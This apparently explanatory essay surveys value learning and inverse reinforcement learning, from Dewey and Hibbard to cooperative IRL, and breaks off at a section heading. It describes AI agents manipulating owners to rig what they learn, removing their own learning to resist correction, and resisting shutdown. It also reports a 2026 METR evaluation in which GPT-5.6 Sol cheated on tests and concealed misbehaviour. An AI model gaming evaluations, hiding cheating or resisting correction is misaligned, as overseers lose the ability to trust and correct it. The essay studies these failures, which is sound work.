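Dewey's agent scores a future by the beliefs about value that it would hold in that future. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why this makes sense with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace. If the drone will learn on the way where you want to eat, it should plan on having that information.

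The trouble is that the agent's actions affect what it finds out. Suppose the cleaning robot can pester its owner until he says "rubbish", and $P_2$ assigns 99% probability to $U_1$ whenever he says that. The robot will pester him, because throwing the papers away afterwards scores $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-5) = 0.94$, which is higher than the 0.85 it expects from an honest question.

A better $P_2$ would prevent this. If the owner says "rubbish" under pressure regardless of what the papers are, his answer carries no information and the robot's confidence should stay at 70%. More generally, an agent that updates correctly by Bayes' rule can't expect to move its own beliefs in a direction it chooses. But it needs a correct model of how people's answers depend on what they want, and building that model was already the hard part of the problem.

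*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which some types of agents have an incentive to manipulate the process by which they learn their values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem entirely. Engineers can also avoid it by finishing the learning before the agent starts to optimise. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues) studies the harder case of an agent that learns and optimises at the same time throughout a single lifetime.

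*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes rigging from the behaviour Ring and Orseau described, in which an agent "directly wireheads" by deluding itself in order to satisfy its utility function. A value learner might have no incentive to do that and still rig the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

### Caring about the world behind the observations

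Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, thought Ring and Orseau's agents went wrong because their utility functions depended only on observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first learn a model $q$ of its environment and then compute utility from the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't see. The cleaning robot would value a clean floor in its model of the kitchen, rather than a clean picture from its camera. Covering the camera with a photograph of a spotless floor would only make the robot less sure whether the floor was clean.

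Hibbard demonstrated this with an environment that has three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. The variables follow a predictable sequence, but with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. An agent that overwrites its observations no longer sees the disturbances. The chance of having none in 50 steps is only $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, so its guesses get worse. The agent expects to lose points this way, so it leaves its observations alone.

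Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this by example and not proved it for a broad class of agents. He added that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for utility functions that depend only on the part of the state unaffected by delusion, though Hibbard considered his own functions different in spirit.

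In this proposal the agent learns a model of the world, but its designers still specify what matters, and they have to do so before the model exists. Hibbard's example was a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". Once the agent has learned its model, software has to find the parts that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this would be available, which is a large assumption for a neural network, because its parameters aren't labeled with what they represent.

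In a shorter note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he argued that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This holds for beliefs that the agent tests by pursuing its goals. But if the software treats "healthy" as "has no recorded symptoms", the agent can score perfectly by its own standards while John Smith gets sicker.

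### Learning from labeled outcomes

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) also wanted the agent to learn what matters. MIRI published the report in January 2015 as the last of six on its research agenda. Soares dismissed reward signals in a footnote, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control of its reward channel.

Soares didn't think people could write the utility function by hand either. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that a machine could act to produce positive human emotions, as detected by a trained recognizer, and had later acknowledged the flaw. Soares described outcomes by the number, size and moral worth of the happy-looking, human-shaped objects they contain. Ordinarily these objects are people about two metres tall, but a system that maximizes only their number would do best by making tiny imitations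 with no moral worth. If people forbid one way of making the imitations, the system will look for another, because it is still maximizing the number.

His alternative was to have the system rate outcomes in its world model and adjust these ratings using labeled examples. Most of the report is about what could go wrong with this.

One problem is that the system might stop itself from learning. Suppose it currently gives a high rating to mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, and it can predict that more training data would lower this rating and lead it to make fewer dolls. Making fewer dolls is a loss by its current ratings, so it removes the part of itself that learns. Soares wanted systems to be "corrigible", meaning that they have no incentive to resist correction, but he said no complete proposal existed.

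This is the reverse of the problem with Dewey's agent. An agent that judges plans by its future values has a reason to steer what it learns, while one that judges them by its current values has a reason to stop learning. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, later defended using the current reward function because an agent then gains nothing by tampering with its future one. But for the same reason, the agent gains nothing from its makers' corrections, so its makers still need another way to make it accept those corrections.

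Labels also have to remain usable when the world model changes. Soares imagined programmers who want diamond and label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. If it fails to find any carbon, it rates all likely outcomes equally, so its behaviour would depend on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are fundamental. This is Hibbard's matching problem, but it can recur whenever the model improves. Soares suggested using the improved model to reinterpret the old training data, but thought formalizing this would require new ideas.

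Finally, the examples might not cover everything that matters. Soares retold an old machine learning parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the ones without came from a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. It also did well on the withheld photographs because they differed in the same way. A value learner should notice such gaps and ask about them, but it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and altitude, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether happy people need brains. To ask good questions, it already has to know roughly what people care about.

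Soares thought a system with a good model of its operator might be able to work out the operator's preferences from the model and act on them, a design he called "do what I mean". He counted inverse reinforcement learning as an early version, but objected that existing methods defined preferences over observations. If the operator asked such a system to hide a friend who was in danger, it could abandon the friend, report that he was safe, and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusted the report might prefer what he saw, although he would be horrified to learn what had happened.

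This design also gives the system a reason to change the operator's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid it from influencing the operator, because every question it asks does so a little.

### Dewey's principle and the evidence from 2026

Dewey (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, named the idea that designing a good reward becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous. The Atari network could only move a joystick, so it had few ways to raise its score without playing the game. An agent that writes and runs programs has more ways to score well without doing its task, such as finding the file that contains the answers. The longer an agent works without supervision, the more its designers depend on the reward being right.

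Reward design gets harder as constraints are added, even in small control problems. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a search for the right weights on one, two and three behavioural constraints, with seven values for each weight. That makes 7, 49 and 343 combinations, and ten constraints would make about 282 million. The thesis concludes that this approach "clearly does not scale". Expert knowledge can shorten the search, and the result concerns complicated tasks rather than capable agents, so it supports only part of Dewey's principle.

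Better evidence about capable agents came in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counted exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallowed, as cheating. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

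| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also explains. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught all the cheating, because any it missed would count as success.

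This fits the first half of Dewey's principle very well. Depending on a scoring rule, the model could handle tasks of about a day and a half or of more than six weeks, counted in eight-hour working days. The evidence that rewards become harder to design is weaker. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it thought that the prompts and task wording could affect the rate. The cheating wasn't confined to METR's tests, though. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledged instances of it in its own documentation.

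This evidence doesn't show that the model seeks reward as Ring and Orseau's agent does. METR was testing a finished model, and stealing an answer is different from overwriting the score. It is also unclear whether better knowledge of people's values would have helped. METR noted that the model also concealed misbehaviour, which suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the whole problem.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Adding a penalty for cheating to the reward could teach them to do this, since a model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by hiding its cheating better. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR said it changed none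 of its conclusions as a result.

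## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-developed method for inferring a goal from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, whereas an IRL program observes a policy and infers a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. IRL began as an engineering tool, useful for machines that learn to drive by watching people, and by 2015 Russell was proposing it as a way to teach machines human values.

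### Which rewards explain a policy?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with a given policy. Suppose the world has finitely many states, and call the action that the policy takes in each state $a_1$. The matrix $P_a$ lists the probability that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state, and $R$ lists the reward for being in each state. The long-run value of following the policy is then

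$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, which means $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds. A reward of zero therefore explains any behaviour at all, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

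Zero is one of many unhelpful answers. If a woman decides each day whether to spend the next day at home or at a café, and always picks the café, the condition reduces to $R_{\text{café}} \ge R_{\text{home}}$. Rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for home satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and 0. So do −1 and −5, which would mean she dislikes both places.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and predicting where she will be tomorrow doesn't require knowing her exact rewards. But suppose the café introduces an entry fee that lowers her reward by 10 points per visit. She should now stay at home if her rewards were 1 and 0, but pay the fee if they were 1,000 and 0. A machine that buys tickets on her behalf needs the correct rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to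 a reward that leave different kinds of data unchanged, so researchers can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular use.

More observations of the same routine won't help, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. They showed that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided the agent's choices contain a particular kind of randomness. The entry fee is a change of this kind, and the woman's response to it would reveal something that a year of free visits could not.

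### Choosing among the candidates

Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the café 1 and home −1. This method rules out the zero reward, but only by assumption, because nothing the woman did shows that she hates being at home.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cared more about performing well than about finding the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether a car is on a motorway or turning left:

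$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$, $w$ lists their weights, and $\mu(\pi)$ lists the feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under policy $\pi$. The policy's expected return is $w^\top\mu(\pi)$, so a learner whose feature counts match the expert's has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the weights are.

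The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats this until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a small advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes few iterations and produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, although "we may never recover the expert's reward function". Such a policy is good enough for a car that will drive the same kind of roads as the expert, but much less useful for a machine facing choices that no person has made, because that machine needs the weights themselves. The guarantee also fails if the expert cares about something that isn't on the list of features.

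Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. For a set of observed choices $D$, in which the person took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$,

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*_R(s_i,a)}}$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ if the reward is $R$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she makes fewer mistakes.

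Allowing for mistakes also deals with the zero reward. If the woman cared about nothing, this model would predict that she picks the café half the time, and ten café days in a row would have a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Under a reward that makes the café 90% likely each day, the same ten days have a probability of about 35%, which is roughly 350 times as high.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with modelling people one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a road at first and split later. At A, the driver has two equally good actions, so the model gives each a probability of 50%. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The percentages are different for the trip back from B to A, although the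 routes are still equally good.

Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Many probability distributions over routes match the observed feature counts, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. In a world without chance events, such as a road map, that distribution has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

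where $\zeta$ is a trajectory, $f_\zeta$ its feature counts, $\theta$ the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so one extra point makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The three equally good routes get a third each. Training compares the feature counts of the real trips with those that the model expects. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model expects, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns, and it continues until the counts agree.

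### What taxi drivers' routes revealed

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS receivers recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The researchers split this data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end points.

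| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements were statistically significant, but the lead over the action-by-action model was only about one percentage point of distance. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route already correctly predicted about 72% of the distance. Learning preferences helped, but much of what the drivers did could be predicted without a detailed model of what they wanted.

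The experiment also measured how well the model predicted routes, not whether it had learned the drivers' values, since nobody had their true weights to compare with the learned ones. One learned weight added a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which helped to penalize routes made of many short roads. That weight may partly reflect a dislike of junctions and partly how the map divides roads. The difference doesn't matter for predicting routes, but a city planner who used the weights to decide what drivers want would need to know how much of the weight came from each.

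### Strong preferences and careful choices

Noise in people's choices carries information about how much they care. If someone picks the first of two options 80% of the time, she presumably prefers it, but less strongly than if she picked it every time. With utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, the same kind of exponential model gives

$$\frac{e^{\beta u_1}}{e^{\beta u_1}+e^{\beta u_2}} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta\,(u_1-u_2) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

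If $\beta = 1$, the first option is better by 1.39, and if $\beta = 2$, by only 0.69. A careless person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weak one can therefore choose the first option equally often, and more observations of this choice would only make the 80% estimate more precise. The data determine the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so inferring one requires assuming the other.

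Comparing several choices helps if $\beta$ stays the same. Suppose the woman picks the better option about 94% of the time in another choice, which is odds of 16 to 1. Since $\ln 16$ is twice $\ln 4$, the gap between those two options is twice as large. But she may simply have paid more attention the second time. The problem is worse when a machine has to compare people. If one person picks tea 80% of the time and another picks it 94% of the time, their choices don't show who would suffer more if the tea ran out.

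### Russell turns an engineering tool into a safety proposal

None of this work depended on concern about superintelligence. Ng and Russell had suggested two uses for IRL, learning skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Russell made the safety argument later, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment published in November on the website Edge. He argued that the main danger from AI was competent decision-making in pursuit of the wrong objective. In the central passage, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford quoted, he wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a car that minimizes only travel time would ignore fuel, comfort and safety, all of which human drivers weigh against speed.

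He concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as part of their job. He also thought people would need to solve the problem even for fairly unintelligent systems, since household robots and self-driving cars have to respect many human values.

Two months later, Russell proposed a method in his answer to Edge's 2015 question, "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" Nearly 200 people answered the question, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). Russell complained that AI researchers treated the utility function as somebody else's problem. He wanted to expect machines, as we expect people, to learn what is desirable as well as what is true. One possibility he raised was a form of IRL in which a household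 robot would watch its owner and learn what she values. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, from the same month, also suggested IRL.

### Would the robot want coffee?

Russell argued that a robot should learn what its owner values and help satisfy those values, without adopting her desires as its own. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that coffee is good for her in some circumstances. If it instead learned that coffee is rewarding and maximized that reward, it might drink the coffee itself.

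This is a good answer, but IRL doesn't provide it automatically. In the driving experiments, the learner took the expert's place, so it made sense to give it the expert's reward. A household robot has to be rewarded when it brings its owner coffee, not when it has coffee itself. The designers have to build this distinction into the problem before any learning starts.

The other worry is that people often don't act in their own interest. Russell admitted that they are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed" and that values vary between regions. A program that assumes people act nearly optimally will treat their systematic mistakes as preferences. Russell still gave five reasons for optimism. There is plenty of data about what people do, machines can share what they learn about common human values, and companies have an economic incentive to solve the problem. He also thought that learning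 values was not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works, and that uncertainty would make a machine cautious.

Russell included what people write about actions as well as the actions themselves, which strengthens the point about data. If a man smokes every day but often writes that he wishes he could stop, his writing is evidence against the simplest reading of his behaviour. But raw records are difficult for IRL to use. Steinhardt and Evans later pointed out that the algorithms need a list of states and actions as input, and a film of two pilots flying a plane doesn't include one. Someone first has to decide what counts as an action. If an attacker strikes one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the program can't learn from the film whether his response reveals anything about his values, because the film doesn't show the mental process behind it.

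Steinhardt and Evans also showed that a model with the wrong reward might still predict behavior accurately. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but small errors in the details could easily do worse. Training only for predictive accuracy would then select the model with the wrong values. Closer observation might reveal that she works like someone with a goal, but Steinhardt and Evans warned that simpler models have sometimes predicted better than models that captured the underlying mechanism.

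This makes it hard to accept Russell's claim that values are no harder to learn than other facts, because a wrong belief about the woman's goal might not produce a noticeably bad prediction until day 100.

His last reason is the most promising. A risk-averse machine that starts with a very broad range of hypotheses about what people value should study and ask questions at length before doing anything serious. Dewey's value learner, which left the papers on the floor while it was unsure about them, behaves this way. But the range has to include the truth, and Russell himself said nobody yet understood how much a more capable machine would magnify the harm from small errors in its values.

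### Making the person a teacher

In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her might act differently to help it. Russell's slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* already briefly sketch "cooperative IRL", in which machines would learn rewards for several agents such that their joint behaviour serves people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the idea into a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

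The model is a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The human takes actions $a^H$ and the robot takes actions $a^R$. They share the human's reward, but only she knows $\theta$, the numbers that describe what she values. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and learns from what she does. Because it has no separate reward, it can't end up drinking the coffee for its own sake. Researchers also call such games assistance games.

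The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarizes the main result, that a human who acts optimally in isolation, as ordinary IRL assumes, can be a worse partner than one who teaches. In a small example of this, an owner gets 0.55 points from each coffee and 0.45 from each tea. Today she can take two coffees, two teas, or one of each. The robot knows only that the two values add up to 1. Afterwards it will order 30 coffees, 30 teas, or a mixed box with 18 of each.

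If she thinks only of today, she takes two coffees, worth 1.10 points instead of 1.00 for the mixed pair. The robot concludes that she prefers coffee, probably by a lot, and orders 30 coffees, which give her 16.5 points. If she takes the mixed pair instead, a robot that expects to be taught concludes that she likes both about equally and orders the mixed box, which gives her 18. She gives up 0.10 points today to teach the robot and gains 1.5 later. This works only if the robot treats her choice as teaching, because a robot that assumed she was thinking only of today would misinterpret it.

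The framework also offers an answer to the shutdown problem that Yudkowsky posed in 2013. In slides that MIRI published, Russell argued that a robot that is unsure of the human's objective has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because the human will switch it off only if that leads to a better outcome by her own standards, which are also the robot's.

How well this works depends on how often the human is wrong. Suppose the robot believes a plan is worth 1 with probability $p$, where $p > 1/2$, and −1 otherwise. Going ahead has an expected value of $2p-1$. If the robot lets a human decide, and she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ whether the plan is good or bad, the expected value is $p - e$. The robot should therefore defer only if $e < 1-p$. At 80% confidence, it should defer to a human who is wrong less than 20% of the time, but at 99% confidence, it should defer only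 to one who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A robot that becomes confident in the wrong values is therefore unlikely to let anyone correct it.

Solving these games also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, but at every step that agent has to choose a rule that assigns a human action to each possible $\theta$. With 5 actions and 10 possible values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$ such rules, or almost 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows $\theta$, and it dropped the requirement that she be rational. In the larger games that the new method could solve, the human taught and the robot learned from the lessons, as the theory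 predicts.

Assistance games have remained mainly a research framework in 2025 and 2026, while companies train their chatbots on human ratings. To train a general assistant with an assistance game, developers would need a set of possible human objectives broad enough to cover whatever people ask for, and a model of how people's words and actions depend on those objectives. They would still need that model if the person acted as a teacher. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the relationship between human preferences and behaviour too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

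## Learning preferences from people who are mistaken or inconsistent

Standard IRL allows only for random mistakes, which average out over enough data, but many real mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a shop has closed will stay away every day, and more data will only strengthen a program's inference that she dislikes the shop.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modeled a person who can make two systematic mistakes, so that a program could infer her preferences and mistakes together. She may act on false or uncertain beliefs, and she may be time-inconsistent, which means she makes a plan and later abandons it although nothing has changed.

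### How a preference reverses

Psychologists and economists often model time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward $r$ that is $d$ steps away has a present value of

$$V = \frac{r}{1+d}$$

Suppose a woman can have a reward of 6 or, two steps later, a reward of 10.

| When she chooses | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the 6 is available at once | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | 6 |
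| Two steps earlier | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 | Tie |
| Five steps earlier | 6/6 = 1 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10 |

A person choosing between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that arrives two time steps later may prefer the larger one while both are far away, then switch when the smaller one gets close. The constant discount factor $\gamma$ of ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce this switch, because it makes the larger reward worth $10\gamma^2/6$ times as much as the smaller one at every distance.

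An observer who sees her take the 6 and assumes that she is consistent can explain the choice in two ways. Either the smaller reward is worth more to her, or she cares very little about the future ($\gamma$ below about 0.77). Both explanations predict that she would also choose the 6 five steps in advance, but she does not. If the observer watches her make ten choices on the spot and five in advance, she takes the 6 two thirds of the time, and the observer would naturally conclude that she mildly prefers it and is rather careless. An assistant that acted on this conclusion would keep offering her the reward she plans to avoid.

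Evans and colleagues set their examples on a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. They call her a Naive agent because she plans as if her later self will rank the options as she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own choices correctly, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

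Using the numbers above, suppose the donuts (6) are five steps away and the cafe (10) is seven steps away by the short route. Beth knows that if she takes the short route she will end up with the donuts, which are worth 1 to her at the start. An eight-step detour to the cafe is worth 10/9, or about 1.11, so she takes the detour. Alice takes the short route because she expects to reach the cafe, which is worth 1.25 to her at the start, but she ends up with the donuts.

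### The model of the chooser

In the full model, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with a probability that rises with the utility she expects from it:

$$C(a; s, d) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rationality parameter under another name, and $d$ is how many steps ahead she is thinking. Her expected utility has two parts, one for the action itself and one for what comes after it:

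$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

$U(s,a)$ is the utility of the action itself, and the constant $k$ controls how steeply she discounts. The table above uses $k=1$, and $k=0$ removes the discounting. The last term adds the utility she expects from everything that follows, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action she expects to take there.

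Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict $a'$, the action they will take in $s'$. A Naive agent draws it from $C(s', d+1)$, as though she will still evaluate her options as delayed when she reaches $s'$. A Sophisticated agent draws it from $C(s', 0)$, which is how she will actually choose.

To allow for false beliefs, the model gives the agent a probability $p(s)$ for each possible state of the world, such as the noodle shop being open. When she observes something, she updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and averages expected utility over the updated probabilities. Her initial beliefs can be badly wrong, but she always updates them correctly. Real people often don't, so the model covers only part of what "ignorant" might mean.

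A complete candidate person is then $\theta = (p(s), U, Y, k, \alpha)$, where $Y$ records whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated. After observing the actions $a_{0:T}$, the program computes

$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

It does this by brute force, listing candidates on a grid of possible values, working out how each would plan, and calculating how likely each would be to take the observed route. It then multiplies that likelihood by the prior, which is uniform within fixed limits. The probability that this person prefers the cafe is the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates who prefer it.

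Evans and colleagues wrote the candidates as short programs in WebPPL, a language that automates the inference, so a researcher can add another bias by editing the program. But the computation needed for exact enumeration grows quickly with the number of quantities. Ten possible values for each of six quantities give a million candidates, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each.

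### Comparing the program with human judges

Given Alice's route, the program inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was Naive. If she was Naive, she had to like the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts. When the noodle shop was closed and Beth might not have known, she could also have been going there for noodles and settled for the cafe. The program gave each of these possibilities a probability.

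In one test, the same person ate donuts at two lunches and went to the cafe for the other. A program that assumes consistency infers that she prefers donuts and must treat the cafe visit as noise. The new program assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe, because she had taken Beth's detour on the day she went there.

Nobody could check this against the truth, because the person was fictional and had only the preferences the researchers imagined. Evans and colleagues therefore asked people to interpret the same routes.

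| Experiment | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Rate four explanations from 1 to 3, knowing that the person was well informed and had shown a preference for the cafe | Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation for Beth's |
| 2 | 31 for Alice's route, 40 for Beth's | Explain the route in their own words, without that background | People and program both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation |
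| 3 | 50 | Say which restaurant the person prefers after the three lunches | 54% said the cafe, compared with the program's 59% |

The first two experiments support the basic idea fairly well. People readily explain odd behaviour with temptation and false beliefs, and they choose between these explanations depending on what they know. In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues reported that people and the program agreed on the top three categories of explanation, but this agreement is looser than it sounds because there were only four categories and the last was "other".

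The third result is weaker still. The reported figure is 54%, plus or minus 7 percentage points, a range that includes an even split. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points. The result can't show that most people infer a preference for the cafe, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count the donuts.

A program that agrees with human judges can also be wrong. If people attribute choices to temptation too often, a program that matches their judgments will too. Evans and colleagues named finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority, along with more realistic settings. In their grid, the program was given a complete map, every possible action, and a list of mistakes that included the right kinds. A company that wants to learn preferences from a million people's browsing histories has none of these.

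### When the right mistake isn't on the list

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans examined what happens when a program infers someone's preferences using a wrong model of that person. In their simplest example, someone walks to a cafe that is closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting his password might appear to enjoy resetting it. If a person takes a drug that doesn't work, he may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences.

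They also ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and doing the work lowers her utility by 1 whichever day she does it. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational Alice would either work on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a program that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the program attributed her behavior on all nine days to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

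The wrong model was most harmful partway through, before the evidence that she cared had arrived. An assistant that acted on day 6 might have cancelled the task for her, and that evidence would then never have appeared. Dewey's cautious value learner would not help here, because its caution depends on uncertainty and this program had almost none.

More data might not help either, if it is the wrong kind. Internet services mostly hold short records of many different people, but recognizing a long-term plan requires watching one person for a long time. Steinhardt and Evans compared this to election polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate gains two points, such polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% did and 4% left. Even a service that follows one user for years may record a student reading course notes every night but miss the exam that explains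 why.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

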